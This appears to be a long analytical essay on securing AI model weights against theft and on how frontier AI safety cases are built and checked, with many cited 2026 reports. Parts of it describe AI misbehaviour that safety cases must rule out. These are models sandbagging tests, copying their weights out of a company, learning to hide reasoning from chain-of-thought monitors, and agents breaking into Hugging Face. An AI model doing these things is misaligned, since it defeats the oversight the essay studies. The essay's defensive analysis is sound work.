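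Much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and reduces the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the safeguard saves it $200 million on average, which is less than the safeguard costs. If the theft would also do $20 billion of harm to everyone else, the safeguard is worth $2.2 billion to society, but a company that considers only its own losses would reasonably refuse to buy it. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a war, which wouldn't reduce the company's profits during peacetime.

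Competition makes this worse. Rosen expects that stopping a capable state would require cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access. These measures could slow the development of new models. A company that accepted the delay alone could lose customers and researchers to a rival that didn't, even if both would prefer that everyone be more secure. Gupta also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who thinks the companies "should frankly be required" to do much more. A legal requirement would put American companies on an equal footing but would not bind their foreign competitors.

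Long lead times give companies a third reason to wait. Thiergart and colleagues aim for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which means planning buildings and chips years before anyone knows whether the models will need that much protection. A company must pay now for a benefit that may never come, but if it waits until the danger is obvious, no amount of spending will make up the lost years. Gekker and colleagues likewise want public investment in measures that no single company can justify commercially, though some of these researchers work for a firm that could profit from that investment.

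I think this argument is strong for the upper levels and weak for SL3. RAND considers SL3 feasible within a year, and it protects against thieves who would directly damage the company's business. If a company is still below SL3, its managers may simply have given the work too low a priority. A job-seeker might therefore contribute more at that level as a well-placed security manager than as another outside researcher, while public or philanthropic money is more useful for SL4 and SL5.

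### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weight security, proposes that the American government pay for much of what the market won't. In a two-to-three-year sprint, the White House would coordinate defence, intelligence and science agencies to develop the tools for SL5. Companies would not have to use them straight away. The aim is to have the tools ready in case a model becomes important enough to need them.

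The work covers software, hardware, staff, buildings and operations:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) would give companies better methods for finding flaws in their software, and the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to replace insecure parts of it.
- Agencies would release or license protections against physical tampering, some of which the government has kept secret, and would fund more secure AI chips.
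- The government would help companies screen staff with access to sensitive systems, which might require changes to employment law. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent.
- The Defense or Energy Department would build a small secure facility for running finished models, then a full-scale data centre that the government owned and a public-private partnership operated.
- Every quarter, teams from the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems as a foreign state would, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

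The proposal deals well with lead times and with harm to others, because taxpayers would fund work that benefits them. It deals less well with competition. Nevo argues that developing the tools need not slow AI progress, but using them might, and the proposal leaves open whether the government would require, reward or only permit their use. A company could therefore still hesitate to isolate its best model.

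The sprint also needs some of the scarcest people in the field. An NSA specialist who joins an AI company strengthens that company but can't lead a government test of its rivals. Nevo estimates that the full-scale data centre would cost tens of billions of dollars but doesn't estimate how many specialists the programme needs. The small facility looks like a better first investment because it could reveal design problems and train staff before anyone commits to the full-scale one. If the whole sprint began in 2027, it would end in 2029 or 2030, at or after the end of the SL5 Task Force's target period.

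### Whether any defence would hold

Some people doubt that any company can keep out a determined state. In 2024, RAND itself thought SL5 was not yet possible, but it is now more optimistic about securing facilities that run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies or governments could build such facilities to SL5 today with proven technology. The design separates the system into strictly isolated parts, uses links that physically limit data to one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs for its most sensitive components.

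Such a facility would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. It might suit an intelligence agency, but not a company that serves millions of customers or trains a new model every few months. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so no one has yet tested the claim against a serious attack. More security work is worth doing even if it only makes a theft take two years instead of two months, or forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations.

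Another worry is that a sufficiently capable AI would get past any defence, so researchers should concentrate on alignment, which means giving AI systems the right goals. Chaver considers this view reasonable, but she thinks security matters most if AI becomes dangerous before researchers have solved alignment, when models may still be weak enough to contain. Her reply carries a lot of weight if you expect AI to take several years to go from harmless to unstoppable, but little if you expect that to happen within weeks.

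RAND based its levels partly on how many skilled people an attacker could employ, but AI may already let three people do the work of a larger team. SL3 may therefore stop fewer attackers now than RAND expected in 2024. Defenders can use the same tools, but Nevo expects them to adopt them more slowly because they have to evaluate and approve new software first.

Encryption may also become less dependable. According to Daily Sabah, the NSA warned in December 2026 that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. SL5 relies on encryption to protect links between sites and to keep weights unreadable outside the chip. A hardware limit on outgoing data would still work if that encryption failed, so such limits are a good subject for a new engineer.

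### Power and pre-emptive attack

Tighter security could also make the world more dangerous. If one company has by far the strongest AI and nobody can steal it, that company might keep its advantage for years. A rival government that could neither copy nor match the model might bomb or sabotage the company's data centre. Chaver lists both possibilities among the arguments against working in security.

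Theft is a poor remedy for concentrated power, because it gives the model to one more government or criminal group rather than to the public. It could even concentrate power further. Arnold fears that espionage could help China reach advanced general AI first and gain a strategic monopoly. Outside oversight of the company would address the problem more directly, but strict security can make oversight harder. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems, and each evaluator adds to the number of people with inside access. Engineers could help by designing ways for evaluators to inspect a model without being able to copy it.

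The danger of a pre-emptive attack is harder to answer. A government that had stolen the weights might still fear an opponent with more computing power, so leaving the weights exposed wouldn't reliably prevent an attack. It might make an attack less tempting in some crises, but there is no good evidence on how often. This gives anyone planning a national SL5 programme a reason to consider how other governments would react, but I don't think it is a reason to avoid protecting weights from criminals.

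### What a few months are worth

If open models trail the best closed ones by only four months, it would not be worth spending $1 billion to stop a thief from getting an ordinary chat model four months early. This objection to protecting weights is weaker in several situations.

The published lag doesn't cover models a company keeps private, since outsiders can't test them. Anthropic's August report described an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than any Anthropic had released. Mowshowitz notes that it was only about a month of progress ahead on Anthropic's general index, but scored 62.8% on a test that involved diagnosing problems from the company's own research, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A thief who stole Model 2 would gain the public lag plus the time the company had kept it private.

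A short lead can also grow if the stolen model speeds up research. If the model doubles the thief's research speed, the thief does eight months' work in the four months before an open equivalent arrives, a gain of four months. With the tenfold speedup that Hobbhahn worries about, the thief would do 40 months' work in that time, a gain of 36 months. Chip shortages and the time experiments take would reduce these gains, but the first model that can greatly speed up AI research still deserves much more protection than its lead on ordinary tests would suggest.

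A lead of several months may also help defenders. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, predicted at the end of July 2026 that a Chinese model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos would exist by early 2027 at the latest. Mythos Preview was already in use by April 2026, so the lag would be roughly eight to eleven months. Organisations could use that time to fix weaknesses before hostile groups had a model able to find them. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, similarly want to extend the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks. The extra time helps less if defenders can't use the best models either. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face had to investigate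 with a Chinese open model because it couldn't rely on an American one.

The lag is also a poor measure of what a thief gains by staying inside the network, where they can copy each new model as the company finishes it instead of waiting four months for an open equivalent. Finding and removing such an intruder may therefore be worth far more than preventing one theft, even if each stolen model would have had an open equivalent within months.

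## How a safety case is written and tested

A safety case is meant to show that a developer can use its model safely, which securing the model's weights against theft doesn't show. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers have since written safety cases for aircraft, cars and tall buildings, and interest in using them for frontier AI has grown quickly since 2024.

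### The seven steps

A developer would go through roughly these steps, returning to earlier ones as problems appear:

1. Fix the system (with any tools, memory and filters), its use and the tolerable risk.
2. State the top claim, such as "deploying this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk".
3. Split that claim into smaller ones that together are enough to establish it, and keep splitting until someone could check each one.
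4. Attach evidence to the lowest claims. It can be test results, experiments with people, expert judgement or records of how the company works.
5. Look for defeaters, which are facts or doubts that would undermine part of the argument. Answer each one, or record the risk that remains.
6. Estimate how confident a decision-maker should be in the top claim.
7. Revise the case whenever the model, its use or the threat changes, until the developer retires the system.

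Each split of a claim into smaller claims depends on an assumption, usually that the smaller claims cover everything in the larger one. Writers record these assumptions as side-claims so that critics can challenge them directly.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't find flaws in software because it failed a test. Evidence that the model found a flaw last week would rebut the claim. A fault that spoiled half the test runs would undermine the evidence. An undercutting defeater would be that the test allowed only ten minutes for work that attackers do over several weeks, so the result could be accurate and still not support the claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for each defeater, its possible impact and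 the assumptions behind it, especially when the writer dismisses it. Without that record, a later reviewer can't tell whether someone answered a doubt or just deleted it.

### A cyber argument from top claim to test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) contains an inability argument for a hypothetical model. The developer claims that the model is too weak to create unacceptable cyber risk, even with every safeguard removed. An earlier sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) similarly lists dangerous capabilities and evidence that the model lacks each one.

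The template splits cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. It then splits the conventional attacks into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The table shows the steps from one risk model to the test.

| Step | Claim | Support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The system can't make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | Threat research and expert advice | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
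| Practice tasks | Failure on two sets of hacking tasks means that this risk model is of no concern | Experiments with people, and expert judgement | The developer chose tasks that the model does badly |
| Test result | The system doesn't lift non-experts to the apprentice standard on those tasks | Scores and an independent review | Testers made errors in running or reading the test |
| Testing effort | The testers drew out the model's full ability | Many rounds of better prompts, tools and extra training | Attackers have better data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

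The technical non-expert might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and a few weeks to spare. An apprentice has worked in cybersecurity for one to three years. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

One set of tasks tests finding weaknesses in software and the other tests exploiting them. Both use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the tester hides a random string in a computer system and the solver has to break in to find it. Scoring is easy, since the solver either finds the string or doesn't. Deciding which score should cause alarm is harder, because it requires knowing how well people do without the model. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 15% of the tasks and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts using the model solve 25%, the claim survives this test, but if they solve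 45%, it fails. Testers would also let the model work alone as an agent, since a non-expert with some technical skill could build an agent that achieves more than the model does in a chat window.

A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the testers tried hard to elicit it. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the model has the ability, and a model without it would always fail the test. If a careless test would miss the ability half the time, a failure raises the reviewer's confidence that the model lacks it to only 67%. If a thorough test would miss it just 5% of the time, a failure raises that confidence to 95%.

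The template also has a gap that better testing wouldn't close. It covers only whether the model makes an attacker more skilled, but a model could also let an already skilled attacker hit a thousand targets instead of ten. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a way to measure the scale and frequency of attacks too.

For novel attacks the template relies on a quick response, because developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined. The developer promises to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Barrett, Fox and colleagues filled in this branch with hypothetical figures, in which the developer would detect the attack and shut the model down within seven days, and the damage in that time would stay below $1 billion. The seven-day figure depends on detection, revision and shutdown following one another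 without delay, although a company would have strong commercial reasons to hesitate. The damage limit is based on past attacks and depends on AI not making new ones worse. The shutdown plan also would not work for an open-weight model or one that someone has already stolen.

### When the model outgrows the argument

In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A developer can't give a model that rating and also argue that it is too weak to help a data analyst attack a power company. Goemans and colleagues had written about a hypothetical system, so OpenAI was not withdrawing a case built on their template.

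The wording of the top claim can stay the same, but most of the argument below it has to change. The developer now has to show that the model won't cause unacceptable harm with its safeguards in place. Writers of safety cases call this a control argument, although it covers misuse by people as well as the misbehaving models that AI control is about. The important tests now measure whether refusals, filters and access limits hold up against a determined user, and how quickly the company can repair a failure, rather than whether the model can hack.

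The change also makes the case depend on weight security, since a thief can run the model without its safeguards. An inability argument would in principle still hold after a theft, because it already assumes the safeguards are gone.

Developers can plan for this change. Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed a different inability case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and pointed out that the developer was actively working to add many of the abilities that would undermine it. They recommend that a case state which observations would invalidate it. In the example above, that would be a score of 40%. If non-experts using the current model score 25%, and new versions raise that score by five points a month, the developer has about three months to write and test the replacement.

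### A case built on written reasoning

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Julian Schulz, October 2025) proposes a two-part safety case for models that are too capable for an ordinary inability argument. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would detect any written reasoning that gave it a dangerous capability.

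Schulz uses the example of a model that copies itself out of the company. It would have to find its weights, get past the access controls and arrange somewhere to run, which is probably too much to work out without notes. If so, the notes give the monitor a chance to catch it. This works as long as the dangerous part is visible, even if the notes aren't a complete or honest record of the model's thinking.

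The first part is also an inability argument, but it is harder to test than the cyber one. Cyber testers give the model everything that might help it, whereas testers here have to take away its written reasoning and nothing else. If they block only the official reasoning section, the model can work through the problem in its answer and look more capable than it is without written reasoning. If they allow no extra text, they may underestimate the model, because some models do better even when the extra text is meaningless filler. A model might also fail on purpose. Schulz thought developers could begin such tests immediately and outlined a method, but the roadmap contains no results showing that a frontier model passes.

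For the second part, the developer needs evidence that the model can't disguise its reasoning. Schulz cites experiments in which Emmons and colleagues gave models increasing help with hiding their thoughts. Models that received enough training against the monitor learned to evade it completely. A widely used model will probably come across published advice on hiding its reasoning, so Schulz argues that testers should supply all such advice. It is unclear how much training against the monitor a test should include to match the pressures of ordinary training. There is also no proven way to distinguish a model that can't hide its reasoning from one that is pretending it can't. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evasion, which makes both gaps more serious.

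Even a complete version would cover only harms that require written reasoning, so the developer would need a separate argument for other harms. The first part can also expire, as the cyber case can, because a later model may be able to do more without writing out its reasoning.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose a company relies on three claims: that the model can't do the harm without written reasoning, that the monitor would notice the reasoning, and that staff would stop the model in time. All three have to be true. If the company is 95% confident in each, and the doubts are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%. At worst, the three 5% doubts never overlap and add up to 15%, which leaves 85% confidence. If the same circumstances would make all three claims false, the doubts overlap completely and confidence stays at 95%.

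The problem gets worse as the argument grows:

| Necessary claims | Overall confidence if each is 95% and independent | Worst case at 95% each | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.7% | 85% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 69.8% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 0% | 99.75% |

The second row corresponds to a small fragment of the cyber case. The fragment has seven parts, and a full safety case has many more. Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated that each of the seven parts would need 99.3% confidence for the fragment to reach 95%, whether they multiplied the confidences or added the doubts. They thought this would be very hard to achieve for judgements about future attacks.

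A developer can improve the total by finding two arguments for the same claim, either of which is enough on its own. If each has an 80% chance of being right and their weaknesses are unrelated, there is a 96% chance that at least one is right. As with RAND's layers of security, a shared weakness can remove this benefit. For example, if both arguments rely on tests and the model deliberately underperforms on all of them, the second argument adds nothing.

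These percentages describe confidence in the argument, not the chance of a disaster, since a model can be harmless even if the case for its safety is wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and only one had a positive view. The researchers who developed the calculation say its absolute results mean little, and recommend it for comparing arguments or finding the weakest part of one. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate such figures to give an illusion of rigour. The arithmetic is still useful for checking claims that a 20-part argument is strong because each part is "very likely".

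### What outside reviewers found

Barrett, Bloomfield and Campos Zabala's team examined a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company said a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini fell short. Six reviewers worked on the case about one day a week for three months.

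The reviewers began with the scope and found its terms unclear. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. These uses carry very different risks, so test results that are adequate for a few teams could be far too weak for the whole company.

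Next they looked for counter-examples to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single bad change that nobody was trying to hide got through ordinary checks and reached an important system. A misaligned model with the same access might be able to do similar damage without much stealth.

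The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on the chosen stealth tasks, but only weakly supported Google DeepMind's conclusion that it lacked dangerous stealth abilities in real use. The company had itself listed several defeaters (reasons the argument might fail), but hadn't estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable.

The review has limits too. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to approve a release or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a release decision, which may have been too strict. Some of their objections concern the rules of Assurance 2.0, a framework that Bloomfield helped create. But the undefined harm, the unclear system and the counter-examples would be problems under any framework. The reviewers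 also praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, which made most of these faults easy to find.

### Paper safety and the Nimrod

A safety case can look complete and still miss a fatal hazard. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod already had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who wrote the case had missed the fire hazard and that a careful case would have prevented the loss. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise and left many hazards unresolved.

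Feakins and colleagues cite the review in their discussion of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision rather than test it. An AI company could repeat the Nimrod mistake by treating the lack of disasters with earlier models as evidence that a more capable one is safe. A launch date makes this more likely, because finding a serious defeater the week before would delay the product.

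Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects to safety cases partly for this reason. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that asking developers to argue for safety harms their reasoning, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers writing a good safety case do concentrate on this, throughout development. That is how the method should work, but experienced aerospace and defence organisations wrote the Nimrod's safety case and got it badly wrong. Having outsiders argue that the system is unsafe, as the Gemini reviewers did, addresses Greenblatt's worry more directly than asking the original writers to be careful.

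### Rebuilding the method in 2026

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize earlier AI safety case sketches, including the cyber template, for concentrating on the moment of release. In these sketches, a developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities, finds none and concludes that it is safe. Aircraft makers run tests too, but much of their case rests on engineering decisions made throughout the design. For AI, such decisions might include removing weapons-related text from the training data or rejecting a design that would hide the model's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues also object that the cyber template attaches evidence directly to its claim about novel attacks, without an argument connecting the two. That is a real gap, because having an emergency plan doesn't show that the plan would work in time.

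Feakins and colleagues would start with a list of hazards, remove those that can be removed and reduce the others. A named person or body then has to accept the remaining risk or pay for more work. British regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company can stop when further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. They admit that AI is a difficult case, because even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to justify unlimited spending. They propose the British rule as a solution, but someone still has to decide how much preventing extinction is worth.

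Lee, Zhu and colleagues are less confident that traditional methods will transfer to AI (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026). Aircraft engineers can specify how a part should behave, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore want to connect claims to continuing measurements, so that a change in the model triggers a review. Where nobody knows the correct answer, they would compare the AI with the people or system it replaces. This is practical, but showing that the AI is no worse gives little reassurance if nobody ever checked whether the old system was safe.

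The two approaches can work together. Filtering the training data is a design decision of the kind Feakins and colleagues want recorded, but only tests of the finished model can show whether the filtering worked.

A newer worry is that the person who approves a release may not understand its safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but a coherent case no longer shows this if an AI can write one in an afternoon. They propose that the decision-maker complete a "personal understanding statement" and show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen if conditions changed, challenge it and revise it. The statement would also list what the person doesn't understand and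 whether that matters.

They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The exercise led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the paperwork, which suggests the method can do more than add documents. They designed the tests of understanding but did not give them to anyone. A useful next trial would be to plant a serious flaw in a safety case and see whether the people who pass those tests are the ones who find it.

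## Who writes and who checks safety cases

Developers usually have to write their own safety cases, because only they have the training records, the unreleased model and the people who built it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says developers have a responsibility to be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In 2026, AI companies write risk reports and some internal safety cases, while public institutes and universities mostly write templates and criticism. A few outside groups have begun to check the companies' work. No company appears to have published a case that covers every serious risk from a frontier model.

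AISI made safety cases a research topic in 2024. According to Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, AISI researchers produced the cyber template and a sketch of a case that relies on AI control. AISI can't make a company use either one. Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, tested their own templates on a government system for evaluating tenders. They propose that developers build and update each case, that a government body or accredited firm validate it, and that a registry keep the approved versions so that overseers can trace changes.

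Inside the companies, this work can depend on very few people. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Launch reports call for some of the same skills as safety cases, though they aren't the same thing. Robinson left in autumn 2026 and criticized the company's safety culture.

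### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much of the material for a safety case. According to Mowshowitz, they are meant to set out threat models, evidence, safeguards and risk analyses, and to review past decisions. But they come out every three to six months and give an overall picture of the company's models. A safety case is an argument that one defined system is safe enough for one defined use, and someone has to accept it before that use begins. A reader can't tell from a rating such as "low but not negligible" whether the risk is acceptable, or who decided that it was.

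The August 2026 report shows why the missing structure matters. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes how an internal setting switched off the filters for biological weapons and stopped the logging of alerts on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. The gap lasted 11 months and affected about 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic had a model recheck them, it flagged 1,197. Excluding exchanges by Anthropic's own staff and deliberate tests left 62, and reviewers found no clearly malicious use among them. Anthropic still raised its rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low", partly because similar problems might exist elsewhere.

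The filters had been off since May 2025, but Anthropic's report did not reveal this when it was published about nine months later, in February 2026. A safety case would list "the filters cover all traffic" as a claim that needed its own evidence. The claim might still go untested, but a reviewer could at least see that the conclusion depended on it.

Anthropic also had its model Claude Mythos 5 review the section on misaligned models, with access to many internal messages, confidential documents and source code. The model finished in 24 minutes and judged the section honest overall, but found one passage more reassuring than the facts supported. That finding was useful, but the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, and the section was about whether such models can be trusted. Among human reviewers, METR questioned a risk report's method but agreed that the risk was low, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's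 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Unlike Anthropic's reports, Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro connects test results to a claim about one model and one kind of danger. But its outside reviewers found gaps, such as the lack of a definition of severe harm, and it isn't clear who approved it. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan named only internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve plans for dangerous capabilities.

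### OpenAI's proposal and what followed

In September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed the most demanding rule from any of the three companies. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they may not become as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

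The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives many of the details:

- For alignment, developers would remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit the tests, and track whether models recognise that someone is testing them.
- For containment, they would use versions of the model from the current run to attack the closed environments that hold it, then repair the gaps.
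- For monitoring, they would watch agents live, keep records that nobody can alter, and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.

Under OpenAI's proposed principles for frontier AI training, several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, the Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The leaders responsible for the run would also answer for the case in their performance reviews.

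These precautions are sensible, but they aren't yet an argument for safety, because a developer could take all of them and still not know whether they were enough for a particular model. To use the monitoring item in a safety case, the developer would have to say how many harmful actions the monitor could miss, how much damage those could do, and why that was tolerable. The guidelines also leave out internal and external deployment.

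By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before employees can use a model outside research, and another before it reaches customers. But it is vague about who decides. Decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI has agreed to show safety case documentation to Transluce, one of its outside assessors, but it doesn't appear to have published a case. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the documents contain arguments based on evidence or mainly record that staff completed a checklist.

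### New demand for assessors

Governments and companies are creating more work for people who check AI safety, but mostly they don't ask for safety cases.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to justify why a model's serious risks are acceptable and to state when that justification would no longer hold. They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. One exception applies when a company has searched early and found nobody suitable, so a shortage of evaluators weakens this requirement.

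OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the code and California's transparency law. The framework covers models that the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. OpenAI's own rules therefore largely govern training runs, the subject of the September proposal.

In October 2026, three American agencies published voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend using outside auditors, and starting or resuming runs only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Either a good safety case or a short meeting could satisfy those leaders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the voluntary White House accord.

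| Source of demand | What it calls for | How it compares with a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A justification of acceptable risk and, usually, outside evaluators | Close in content, with less emphasis on a structured argument |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Weaker, since a company can pass an audit without showing that its model is safe |
| California's auditor registry | A public record of auditors | Much weaker, since it concerns who checks and not what they must prove |
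| American agencies' practices | Outside auditors, and leaders satisfied with the risk | Weaker and voluntary |
| White House accord | Independent assessment of controls | Weaker and voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff investigating inside a company | Can supply evidence or criticism for a case |

The value of an audit depends heavily on the standard it uses. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own policy, a company with a weak policy can easily pass. A safety case would give auditors the harder task of checking whether the policy is good enough for the specific model.

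### How much embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI to keep that promise. Six people from METR have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined details from METR's reports but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute any removal. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical chapter of the August risk report, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

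OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo's assignment is the closest to checking a safety case. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims Apollo will test: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These claims depend on one another. If a model can hide its reasoning, finding no attempts during internal use is much weaker evidence, because monitors might have missed them.

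Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will have a team of six for four months, but that OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks, and METR's first assessment covers one large training run.

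Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is a larger gap.

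Assessors also need employees who feel free to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders can't tell which side is right, but either way, other employees may become more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

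### The missing people

Safety cases seem to need more assurance engineers who understand AI. Feakins and colleagues give examples of mistakes that an experienced assurance engineer could have caught quickly. One AI paper proposes turning safety cases into fixed standards, although the method exists partly to avoid fixed standards. The same paper recommends reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases and Britain's defence ministry had already rejected them. Another paper suggests that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weaker systems, but a dangerous system probably needs a careful organisation even more.

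Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson would recruit safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. These experts would have a lot to learn about models, whose abilities often become clear only after training. A good first hire may be someone who has worked on machine learning in cars or medical devices and already knows some safety engineering and some machine learning.

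Safety cases also require AI researchers who can argue from evidence. More tests wouldn't have been enough to justify the conclusion that Google DeepMind drew from the Gemini results. Someone had to ask what else could explain the results and what would have to be true for them to apply across Google. If every frontier training run needs its own case, companies will need people who can do this in weeks, while the model is still changing.

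Independent reviewers are probably the hardest to supply. Giving each of the six companies that signed the White House accord a team as large as METR's at Anthropic would take 36 people. That is more than a third of the 100 full-time staff that the 2025 field count lists at METR, Apollo and AISI together, and those people already have other work. The Hugging Face investigation involved three researchers with six days on site, or at most 18 person-days. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

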